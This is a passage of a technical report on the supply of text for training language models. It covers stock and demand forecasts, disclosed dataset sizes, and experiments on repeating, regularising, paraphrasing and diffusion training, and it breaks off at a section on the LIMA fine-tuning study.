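The rounded estimate of text available for training is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. About 100 trillion of the 300 trillion are unique tokens, and the rest come from counting repeated training on the same text.

In 2022 the same researchers estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it up by 2024. They assumed that such text was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated text, so the researchers raised their estimate fivefold, then raised it again to account for training on the same text more than once. The estimate grew thirtyfold in two years mainly because researchers changed their minds about what counts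 as usable.

The size of the stock therefore depends heavily on how good the text has to be. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) assumes that frontier computing budgets already exceed the supply of unique high-quality text, and mentions that a model may see the best documents up to 30 times in training and the worst only once. The assumption is surely true if the quality standard is strict enough, and it is compatible with a stock of 300 trillion tokens of merely acceptable text.

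### When demand catches up

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. A second projection starts from computing power, C = 6ND. The compute-optimal recipe, which gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computing power, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing N with D/20 gives

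D = √(20C/6),

so data needs grow with the square root of computing power. They gave the two projections equal weight. Demand meets the stock at about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, where the formula gives 408 trillion tokens, close to the 400 trillion or so that they expected the stock to have reached by then. The median date is 2028, and the 80 per cent interval is 2026 to 2032.

Developers can reach that point sooner by overtraining, which means using more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that they do this because running a model also takes computing power. A smaller model needs less of it for every answer, so a developer with many users may save more computing power on answers than it loses by training inefficiently. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. By the formula, the same computing power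 would have trained a compute-optimal model with about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. Meta used more than three times as much text and got a model that needs less than a third as much computing power to run.

Training on k times as many tokens per parameter takes √k times as much text for the same computing power. Fivefold overtraining needs 2.2 times the text, about a year's growth in demand, so the stock would run out in 2027 instead of 2028. Hundredfold overtraining needs ten times the text and would have used up the stock by 2025. Villalobos and colleagues thought that even hundredfold overtraining might maximise profits if demand for answers responded strongly enough to price.

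### Disclosed datasets up to October 2026

The largest training token count a developer has disclosed seems to be 45 trillion, for Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. That count covers images, audio and video as well as text. For models that learn mainly from text, the largest counts have hardly changed in over a year. Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4, both from April 2025. In 2026, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* used more than 35 trillion, up from the 20 trillion or more reported in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), and DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for each of its V4 models.

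At 2.4-fold growth a year, 10 trillion tokens in June 2024 would have become about 77 trillion by October 2026. Either developers have fallen behind the forecast, or those keeping up with it do not publish their figures. A developer who had run short of good text would also report a flat token count, so flat counts don't show that text is plentiful.

Several of the biggest developers do not publish the size of their training datasets. Our World in Data warns that the sizes people quote for GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini Ultra are speculative. Computing power gives a rough idea of the missing figures. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If xAI spent all of that on pretraining, compute-optimal training would use 41 trillion tokens, and tenfold overtraining, roughly what Meta chose for Llama 3, would use 130 trillion. Epoch AI's list of datasets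 includes a figure that high, 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it does not mark which entries are estimates, and this one probably is.

The published counts are hard to compare because they may include machine-written (synthetic) text as well as repeated text. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic, according to VentureBeat. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, used no synthetic text and tried to filter out machine-written pages. It may well have used more human text than developers with larger totals.

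The size of a token varies between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) gives a total of 12.5 trillion tokens for its model's training text, but other companies' tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. About 70 per cent of the text comes from collections that Nvidia released, so two developers' totals may largely count the same documents.

Some documentation gives too little detail to settle such questions. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in that model's training-data document. NVIDIA puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", less than a third of DeepSeek's own figure, and lists the collection method as undisclosed.

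### The arithmetic from 2026

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives two growth rates that allow a simple check on the forecast. Computing power for pretraining grows fourfold a year, and web text grows by 3 per cent. If data needs follow the square root of computing power, they double every year. Starting from Inkling's 45 trillion tokens in July 2026, demand reaches 300 trillion after t years, where

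45 × 2ᵗ = 300, so t = log₂(300/45) ≈ 2.7.

The largest training run would reach the size of the whole stock in the spring of 2029, or about six weeks later if the stock also grew by 3 per cent a year. It would pass 100 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of unique text in the stock, around September 2027, and would then have to repeat text or use something else.

The date when training will use up the available text depends on how fast datasets are assumed to grow. Epoch AI's estimate that computing power grows fivefold a year would imply that data grows 2.2-fold a year and runs out in late 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, based on a table that begins with the tiny datasets of 2010. The largest disclosed counts have grown much more slowly, from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 45 trillion in July 2026.

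| Yearly growth in data | Basis for the rate | Demand reaches 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Largest disclosed counts, April 2024 to July 2026 | mid-2030 |
| 2-fold | Square root of fourfold growth in computing power | spring 2029 |
| 2.4-fold | Trend fitted by Villalobos and colleagues | autumn 2028 |
| 3.7-fold | Later trend from Epoch AI | end of 2027 |

All four dates fall within the 2026 to 2032 window. Epoch AI does not appear to have replaced its 2024 estimate of the stock. In August 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) still cited the institute as saying that high-quality public text could run out within six years, or by 2032.

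Demand for training text grows so quickly that even an uncertain estimate of the stock gives a fairly narrow range of dates for when it will run out. If demand doubles every year, an error of a factor k in the estimate moves the date by log₂ k years. With 100 trillion tokens available, the text would run out in September 2027, and with 1,000 trillion, at about the beginning of 2031. The same rule can be used to judge objections to the estimate, because anything that delays the date by a year has to double the usable stock.

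### Text the estimate leaves out

Most private text is on social media and in messaging apps. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit each hold, then divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such platforms. The estimate based on Reddit's figures was 140 trillion tokens and the one based on Facebook's was 3,000 trillion, so the average they used, 760 trillion, is hardly more than a guess. For messaging, they multiplied 100 billion messages a day by 4.5 tokens each to get about 165 trillion tokens a year. The average message in their source had 5.66 words, and they seem to have multiplied this by their rate of 0.8 words per token when they should have divided. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message, or nearly 260 trillion a year.

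They concluded that private text could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the shortage by a year and a half. The correction would add a few months at most. They doubted that developers would ever use most of this text, because people wrote the messages without expecting anyone to train on them and because the text is split among competing companies. Much of it is also probably worse for training than web pages, since a model learns very little from seeing a routine message such as "See you at six" for the thousandth time.

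Licensing is more realistic, and both Microsoft AI and DeepSeek say that they train on licensed text. But to delay running out by a year, there would have to be as much licensed text as usable public text. Paying people to write new text would not be practical either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

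Developers already train models on images and video, including Inkling and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that Kimi K2.5 learned from about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and judged that neither would change their conclusion much. They counted each image, and each second of video, as 30 tokens. That number is a compromise between an estimate of 3 tokens and the hundreds that image models commonly use, so either total could be wrong by a factor of ten.

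The paper's video total also looks too low given its own assumptions. YouTube users upload about a trillion seconds of video a year, and ten years of that at 30 tokens a second is 300 trillion tokens, three times the paper's figure. But most of what a language model could learn from a video may be in the speech, which is at most 4 or 5 tokens a second. Cameras can produce new footage far faster than people can write, so this objection could become stronger if models can learn much from video that they can't learn from text.

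### Text that developers may lose

The estimate assumes that developers may use any page a search engine can find, but many sites now ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the rules of about 14,000 websites for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). In a single year, sites with about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, barred AI crawlers completely. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28 per cent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of the corpus.

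If developers lost 5 per cent of all usable text, the shortage would arrive about four weeks sooner. Losing 45 per cent would bring it forward by only about ten months. The loss of quality may matter more than the loss of tokens, because the sites that bar crawlers are often the ones that publish careful new writing. The restrictions apply mainly to future crawling, so Common Crawl and the developers keep the copies they already have, and some crawlers ignore the restrictions.

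Machine-written pages make the supply harder to measure. Villalobos and colleagues leave such text out of their estimate, but they cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, slightly more than Inkling's entire training set. Most of this text stays in private conversations, but some ends up on the web. A count of web pages in 2026 would therefore overstate the amount of human writing, and developers have to work to separate the two. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek, for instance, filtered out "batched auto-generated and templated content". Machine-written text may still be useful for training, and developers produce some of it on purpose, but experiments are needed to determine its value.

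### Shortages by language and field

A developer can run short of one kind of text long before the total runs out. Stan cites figures from the web-survey company W3Techs that put Chinese at only 1.3 per cent of web content and English at nearly half. If the same share held for usable text, the 100 trillion unique tokens would include only 1.3 trillion in Chinese. WeChat and Douyin carry a great deal of Chinese writing but do not share their data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy and healthcare.

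The 1.3 per cent figure is uncertain because estimates of each language's share of the web differ widely. Villalobos and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but they cite an observatory of online languages that puts the English share of the web at about 20 per cent. If the observatory is right, Common Crawl misses many pages in other languages, and the web could have 2.25 times as much text as they estimated. That would delay the overall shortage by a little over a year. A Chinese developer can also use English text to teach a model mathematics and programming, though English text probably teaches it much less about local law, idiom and news.

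*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists high-quality code, mathematical text and medical data as other areas where data is acutely scarce. 300 trillion tokens of general web text may be almost irrelevant to a developer who wants a better medical model.

### What happens after the text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to make a rough guess at how much performance developers would lose once the supply of text limits training. They fixed the training text at 300 trillion tokens and let the network keep growing. Larger networks could then deliver as much improvement as a further hundredfold increase in computing power would have brought with unlimited text, but they would need between a hundred and a thousand times as much computing power. Progress would slow over three to six years and then stop. The calculation leaves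 out further gains from repeating or rewriting the text, and it assumes that the law still holds for datasets several times larger than any that developers have disclosed.

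## Experiments on repeating and rewriting a fixed text corpus

Researchers measure the benefit of repeating or rewriting text as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would lower the loss equally. If ten passes over a corpus lower the loss as much as one pass over a corpus seven times as large, the effective data is seven times the size of the original corpus.

### What repeated text is worth

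Until 2023, most large language models were trained on their text only once, and some researchers advised against repeating any of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested that advice by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of the web corpus C4. In their largest comparison, they trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on about 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's final validation loss was only 0.5 per cent higher.

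They summarised their runs in a formula for effective data:

D′ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and R* is a constant that they estimated from the runs. The formula assumes that each pass adds a fixed percentage less than the one before. Their estimate of R* was about 15, which makes each pass worth about 6 per cent less than the last. To predict the loss, they put D′ into the Chinchilla law in place of the number of training tokens. For a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives these values:

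| Epochs | Effective data (billion tokens) | Added by the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 372 | 85 |
| 16 | 1,050 | 38 |
| 40 | 1,490 | 8 |
| Unlimited | 1,600 | 0 |

If the same constant held for all the world's text, and demand for text doubled every year, four epochs would postpone a shortage by almost two years and unlimited repetition would postpone it by four. (Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes some of this gain.)

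Repetition also takes a lot of computing power. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by training much larger models for many epochs. They got the best results with 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and a similar number of epochs, which took about 7,000 times as much computing power as a single compute-optimal pass. If a developer's computing power grew fourfold a year, it would take more than six years to increase that much.

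The formula's inventors acknowledged that it cannot account for models getting worse with more epochs, because the effective data it calculates can only rise. In their experiments, a model trained for 44 epochs ended with a much higher loss than the formula predicts, because its loss began to rise partway through training. They expected suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training text) to prevent this.

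### Overfitting and stronger regularisation

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford showed how much regularisation can help. They asked how low the loss could go on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. With the usual training settings, it did not fall very low, and the best result was 3.75. A model with 300 million parameters improved for several epochs and then began to overfit, or memorise its training text at the expense of new text. Using ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

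Kim and colleagues then raised the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A network needs large, finely adjusted weights to memorise particular documents, and weight decay keeps pulling them back towards zero. Developers commonly set it to 0.1. After tuning it together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, the Stanford team found that 0.8 worked best for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for their largest two. Loss now fell steadily with size, according to the formula

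L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was therefore already within about 0.04 of the limit of 3.43.

Ensembles lowered the limit further. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, each trained from different random weights and with the text in a different order. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the estimated limit was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each model trained for more epochs with less weight decay, even though each then overfitted more. An ensemble of three such models did better than 3.43, the value a single network would approach at infinite size. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theory, is that a passage often contains several clues to the next word, and a single network tends to rely on one of them, while networks with different starting weights learn different ones.

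Combining larger members with larger ensembles gave an estimated limit of 3.17. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That figure depends on two extrapolations, to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text. The advantage was about the same when they repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. If it held for all the world's text, a fivefold saving would offset a little over two years of growth in demand for text.

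In the same paper, Kim and colleagues report an even larger saving in data when they further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used another team's settings, which were clearly not the best. Reducing the batch size alone raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. With better settings, the model trained on 73 billion tokens might have outscored the ensemble.

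Lovelace and colleagues looked for a formula that could predict overfitting without so much tuning. They fitted the Chinchilla law to single-epoch runs, then used it to predict longer runs as if every repeated token were fresh. The amount by which the actual loss exceeded the prediction was the cost of repetition. This cost grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was higher for larger models and smaller corpora. The simplest version of their law adds the term

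P × R × N/U

to the Chinchilla law, where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. A more flexible version with four constants explained 99 per cent of the variation in their multi-epoch runs, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues.

The four-constant version shows how repetition can help at first and then do harm. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, it gives these contributions to the loss:

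| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Between the eighth and sixteenth epochs, the model still gains 0.15 from the extra training but loses 0.35 to overfitting. With four times as many parameters, the overfitting penalty would be more than six times as large, and the best number of epochs would fall from about eight to three or four.

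Lovelace and colleagues then tested their law on the choice between a larger model and more epochs, given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. They calculated the best choice under each of three laws, trained the resulting models and compared their perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Law used to choose | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
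|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old runs, especially since the winning model had about twice as many parameters as any used to estimate the law. It also contradicts the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues to use extra computing power mainly for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the constants in the older study. Muennighoff's team had estimated them from another group's training runs, and they explained only 71 per cent of the variation in their own single-epoch results. With constants re-estimated from their own runs, which explained 99 per cent, the effective-data formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

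Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 per cent. It also raised the loss on a single pass, so it is worthwhile only for developers with enough computing power to repeat the text several times. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the best choice with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.34, compared with 23.13 for the best choice with the usual setting.

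### The value of one more token

Qin and colleagues measured how the benefit of repetition depends on the size of the model and the corpus, and did the same for paraphrased text. Their models were small, with at most 600 million parameters, and they tuned the weight decay. If a developer has D fresh tokens and adds D′ repeated or paraphrased ones, the effective data in their law are

D + ηD′,

where η is the value of an added token as a fraction of a fresh one. When η is 1, an added token is as good as a fresh one, and when it is 0, the token is worthless. Writing r for D′/D, they found that η follows

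η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*)).

As r grows, the total contribution ηD′ approaches R* times D. A corpus of D tokens therefore can't be worth more than D(1 + R*) fresh ones, no matter how often the developer repeats or paraphrases it. This has the same form as the older formula, except that R* is no longer the same for every model. Qin and colleagues fitted it as

R* = K(D/N)^ρ N^σ,

with separate constants for repetition and paraphrasing. Both exponents came out negative, so the ceiling falls as the number of tokens per parameter rises. It also falls when models and their corpora grow in proportion. At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants give approximately these ceilings:

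| Parameters | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

A model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens could therefore gain the equivalent of at most 48 billion more fresh tokens from repetition, which would halve the part of its loss due to limited data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, unlimited repetition would remove about a third of the loss due to limited data, and paraphrasing would have almost no effect.

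Qin and colleagues use the law to distinguish three situations. Training is compute-bound if more repeated or paraphrased tokens would still lower the loss. It is data-bound once more of those tokens would no longer help and only fresh text can improve a model of that size. It is model-bound if the developer has so much text that the loss is near the minimum for the network's size, so only a larger network can help. The compute-bound range narrows as models and their corpora grow together, so developers gain less from extra passes. By extrapolation, the common advice to train for four epochs suits only models with around 3 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, and larger models should use fewer epochs.

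The fitted exponents suggest that the size of the corpus matters more than the size of the model. If D stays fixed and only N changes, the two exponents for repetition almost cancel, leaving R* proportional to N^0.01. The repetition ceilings in the table fall because the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, so larger models also have more text. The uncertainty ranges for both exponents are wide, so the cancellation may not be exact. But a developer who adds computing power but no new text should not assume that repeated text will become less valuable just because the model is larger.

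The extrapolation for paraphrasing is especially doubtful. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document, in formats such as tables and question-and-answer lists. It was larger than every model trained on them, so some of the benefit may have come from the larger model's knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model would have much less to learn from these paraphrases, but it might still learn from those of a more capable model. Qin and colleagues also leave the compute used to write the paraphrases out of their training budgets.

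Even within the range they studied, the law's predictions were only moderately accurate. When they fitted it to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, its predictions for models of 60 to 600 million were typically off by about 8 per cent of the loss. For the 600-million-parameter model in the table, that is an error of about 0.2, while repetition could improve its loss by at most about 0.34.

### Training on masked text

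Changing the training task can keep the same text useful for more passes. A masked diffusion language model, which writes by filling in blanks over several steps, learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the tokens on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same document provides many different prediction tasks, whereas a next-token model gets the same task each time.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 next-token (autoregressive) models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Using the effective-data formula, they estimated R* at about 31 for next-token training and about 500 for diffusion. For diffusion models, repeated text was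 almost as good as fresh text for up to about 100 epochs, compared with about four for next-token models.

Diffusion models eventually overfit. In more than 21,000 training runs, Ni and colleagues found that the models' validation loss falls and then rises as the number of epochs increases. They estimate that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion unique tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss began to rise.

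Next-token models learn faster, however, so diffusion is better only for a developer with a lot of spare computing power. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the computing power at which diffusion catches up grows as U^2.174, where U is the amount of text, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much computing power. For a trillion tokens, their formula gives about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, more than 40 times as many as in the largest known training run. That exact figure is unreliable, because the formula was fitted on at most 100 million tokens, 10,000 times fewer. The result still suggests that diffusion is better suited to a small specialist collection than to the whole web.

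Prabhudesai and colleagues gave both kinds of model the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too low for next-token models on repeated text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with both settings. For models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the losses were:

| Weight decay | Diffusion | Next-token |
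|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.60 | 3.88 |
| Strong | 3.48 | 3.42 |

With strong weight decay, diffusion and next-token models were about equally good at all three sizes that Xu and colleagues compared. Most of the advantage of diffusion therefore came from comparing it with poorly regularised next-token models. The result does not show that next-token training is better, because the reported diffusion loss is an upper bound on the true loss.

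They then added the main feature of gap-filling, hiding random tokens, to ordinary training. Their models predicted the next token twice, once from the original text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden, and learned from both errors. This lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that the technique helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It also raised accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 45 to 55 per cent, but this result is weaker than it looks because random guessing would score 50.

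Prabhudesai and colleagues had also tried hiding tokens from next-token models and found no benefit. They used the usual weight decay, so overfitting may have outweighed any small improvement. They had more success training next-token models on the same text in several word orders. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion models, which supports their view that diffusion models benefit from training on varied prediction tasks.

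### Repeating only the scarce text

Developers usually mix a small amount of valuable text, such as medical papers or text in a less common language, with plenty of ordinary web pages, and repeat only the valuable text many times. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied such mixtures at Apple in more than 2,000 training runs.

One series of runs mixed 50 million tokens of German with an unlimited supply of English. Models with 539 million parameters, trained on about 54 billion tokens, predicted German best when it made up 1.9 per cent of the mixture. That is about a billion German tokens, so these models trained on each German document about 20 times. Across the experiments, the best number of repeats rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The researchers attribute this tolerance for repetition to the fresh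 English text, which keeps changing the network's weights and makes the German harder to memorise. They report similar results for French, Swahili and mathematics.

Larger models overfitted sooner in these runs too, but they reached a lower loss than smaller ones at every length of training. A developer with a small German collection would therefore do better to train a large model on fewer repeats of the German text than a small model on more.

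Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best text with accepting slightly worse text. The top 1 per cent of a web corpus, ranked by a quality filter, contained only 26 million tokens. Even at a tenth of the mixture, this text would be used about 115 times in a training run of 30 billion tokens. At that length, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1 per cent and 2.33 with the top 10 per cent. The quality threshold should therefore be less strict for longer training runs.

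Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to a limited supply of English text could double the effective data, even though they tested the models only on English tasks. Developers who add other material to a specialist corpus may therefore get more out of it than they would expect from the laws for repeating a single corpus.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

Paraphrasing a document gives the model the same content in new words, so memorising the exact wording no longer helps. According to Qin and colleagues, Pratyush Maini and colleagues found in 2024 that rewriting web pages in more structured styles made pretraining about three times faster. In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues reported training five to ten times faster with a mixture that was about 30 per cent rephrased text.

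These figures measure how quickly a model reaches a given loss, not how much text is saved or how low the loss can go on a fixed corpus. A developer with plenty of fresh text could want that speed just as much. The model that does the rewriting has also usually learned from a much larger corpus. When it turns a vague paragraph into a clear question and answer, it may add useful facts from that corpus that the paragraph left out.

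Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the extra text with a model trained only on the original corpus. They trained a network of 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens and had it generate text without a prompt. They then trained a second network of the same size from scratch on a mixture of the real and generated text. It outperformed its teacher and reached a loss of roughly 3.43, the value a single regularised network would approach at infinite size. The best regularised network of 300 million parameters had reached 3.57. When the teacher was an ensemble of eight networks, the new network reached 3.36, keeping 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of its size.

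The generated text contained no information about the world that was not already in the corpus, but it helped because one round of training had not extracted all of that information. The new network may learn what its teacher learned and, because it starts from different random weights, also learn patterns that the teacher missed. It would then behave a little like an ensemble of two networks.

A well-known objection to synthetic text is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. If each new model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare content disappears first, and the output becomes narrower and less accurate. Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a fact appears once in a corpus, and a model trained on that corpus writes a new one of the same size, in which each fact appears as often, on average, as it did in the original. The fact will be missing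 from the new corpus about 37 per cent of the time, and later models cannot recover it. If every later model repeats this process, the chance that the fact has vanished is about 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors then learn.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse does not happen if developers keep the real text and add synthetic text to it. In the example, the fact then stays in every generation's training set, although its share shrinks as synthetic text accumulates. *Pre-training under infinite compute* criticises the comparisons in that study because the models used different amounts of data and computing power. But its own experiment supports the study's conclusion, since the new network improved on its teacher when it trained on real and generated text together. The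 experiment covered only one generation, so it can't rule out slow damage over many.

A developer that keeps the original corpus and labels what its models write can therefore use synthetic text without much risk of collapse. The risk is greater for text collected from the web, where nobody has labelled the machine-written pages. These pages may gradually crowd out new human writing about rare subjects, even though the old human pages remain available. This would make fresh web text less valuable, but it is not a reason for developers to avoid rewriting documents they already have.

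### How far small experiments apply to large models

Nearly all this evidence comes from models and corpora that are tiny by commercial standards.

| Study | Largest model in the repetition experiments | Most unique text |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 178 billion tokens |
| Kim and colleagues, training from scratch | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, runs used to fit the law | 1.1 billion | 6 billion |
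| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 2.5 billion | 500 million |

DeepSeek trained its V4 models on about 20,000 times as much text as the largest corpus in the Stanford team's main experiments. The team's finding that its recipe is equivalent to having about five times as much text would have to hold up to that scale to matter for frontier models. The team's data are compatible with that, but four corpora of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens are a weak basis for extrapolating that far.

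Another difference is the ratio of text to parameters. Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens, less than one token per parameter, compared with 214 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Overfitting is a much more serious danger in the Stanford setting than at Meta's ratio, where there is hardly any. The simplest law from Lovelace and colleagues, with the constant they estimated for the usual weight decay, gives a penalty of only about 0.0003 for four epochs at Meta's ratio. A developer in Meta's position would therefore have no reason to copy a weight decay 30 times the usual value. That could change if computing power keeps growing while the supply of text stays much the same, because networks would become larger relative to their text.

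The Chinchilla law also becomes less reliable as that happens, because in that law the benefit of more text does not depend on the size of the network. Xu and colleagues found that moving from a smaller corpus to a larger one reduces loss more for large networks than for small ones, probably because a small network cannot use everything in either corpus. They fitted a law that allows for this difference, using corpora of up to 300 million tokens, and then predicted the results for 400 million. The new law's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. Calculations that assume the Chinchilla form may therefore underestimate how much a very large network would gain from fresh text.

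The laws' predictions differ most for repetition at large scale, and the old comparison at 8.7 billion parameters offers a rough check. With the constants of Qin and colleagues, a model that reads 44 billion tokens four times should finish with a loss about 2 per cent higher than one that reads 178 billion different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 0.5 per cent. This does not refute the newer law, because the two teams used different corpora and training methods, and the law has a typical error of 3.5 per cent on repeated runs. But the larger models in that experiment gained more from repeated text than extrapolation from smaller ones would suggest. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of unique tokens, the best-supported advice is that a few repeats do little harm. Nobody has published a controlled experiment at that scale to show whether the ceiling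 is nearer to twice the original text or sixteen times.

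## Experiments on the size of fine-tuning sets

A developer who has run out of good pretraining text can still pay people, or use another model, to write more example answers for fine-tuning. How much they help depends on what the model learns from them. One influential view is that fine-tuning teaches a model little more than how to behave like an assistant, and that a thousand good examples are enough for that.

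### The case for a thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, using "alignment" to mean training a model to answer users helpfully. According to the hypothesis, a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and later training only teaches it which of the many formats in its training text to use with users. For example, a base model that responds to a question about eggs with four more kitchen questions may already have learnt how to tell whether an egg is fresh, in which case fine-tuning only has to make it answer.

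"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and filtered the Stack Exchange answers for length, user ratings and an impersonal tone. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks.

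Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples.

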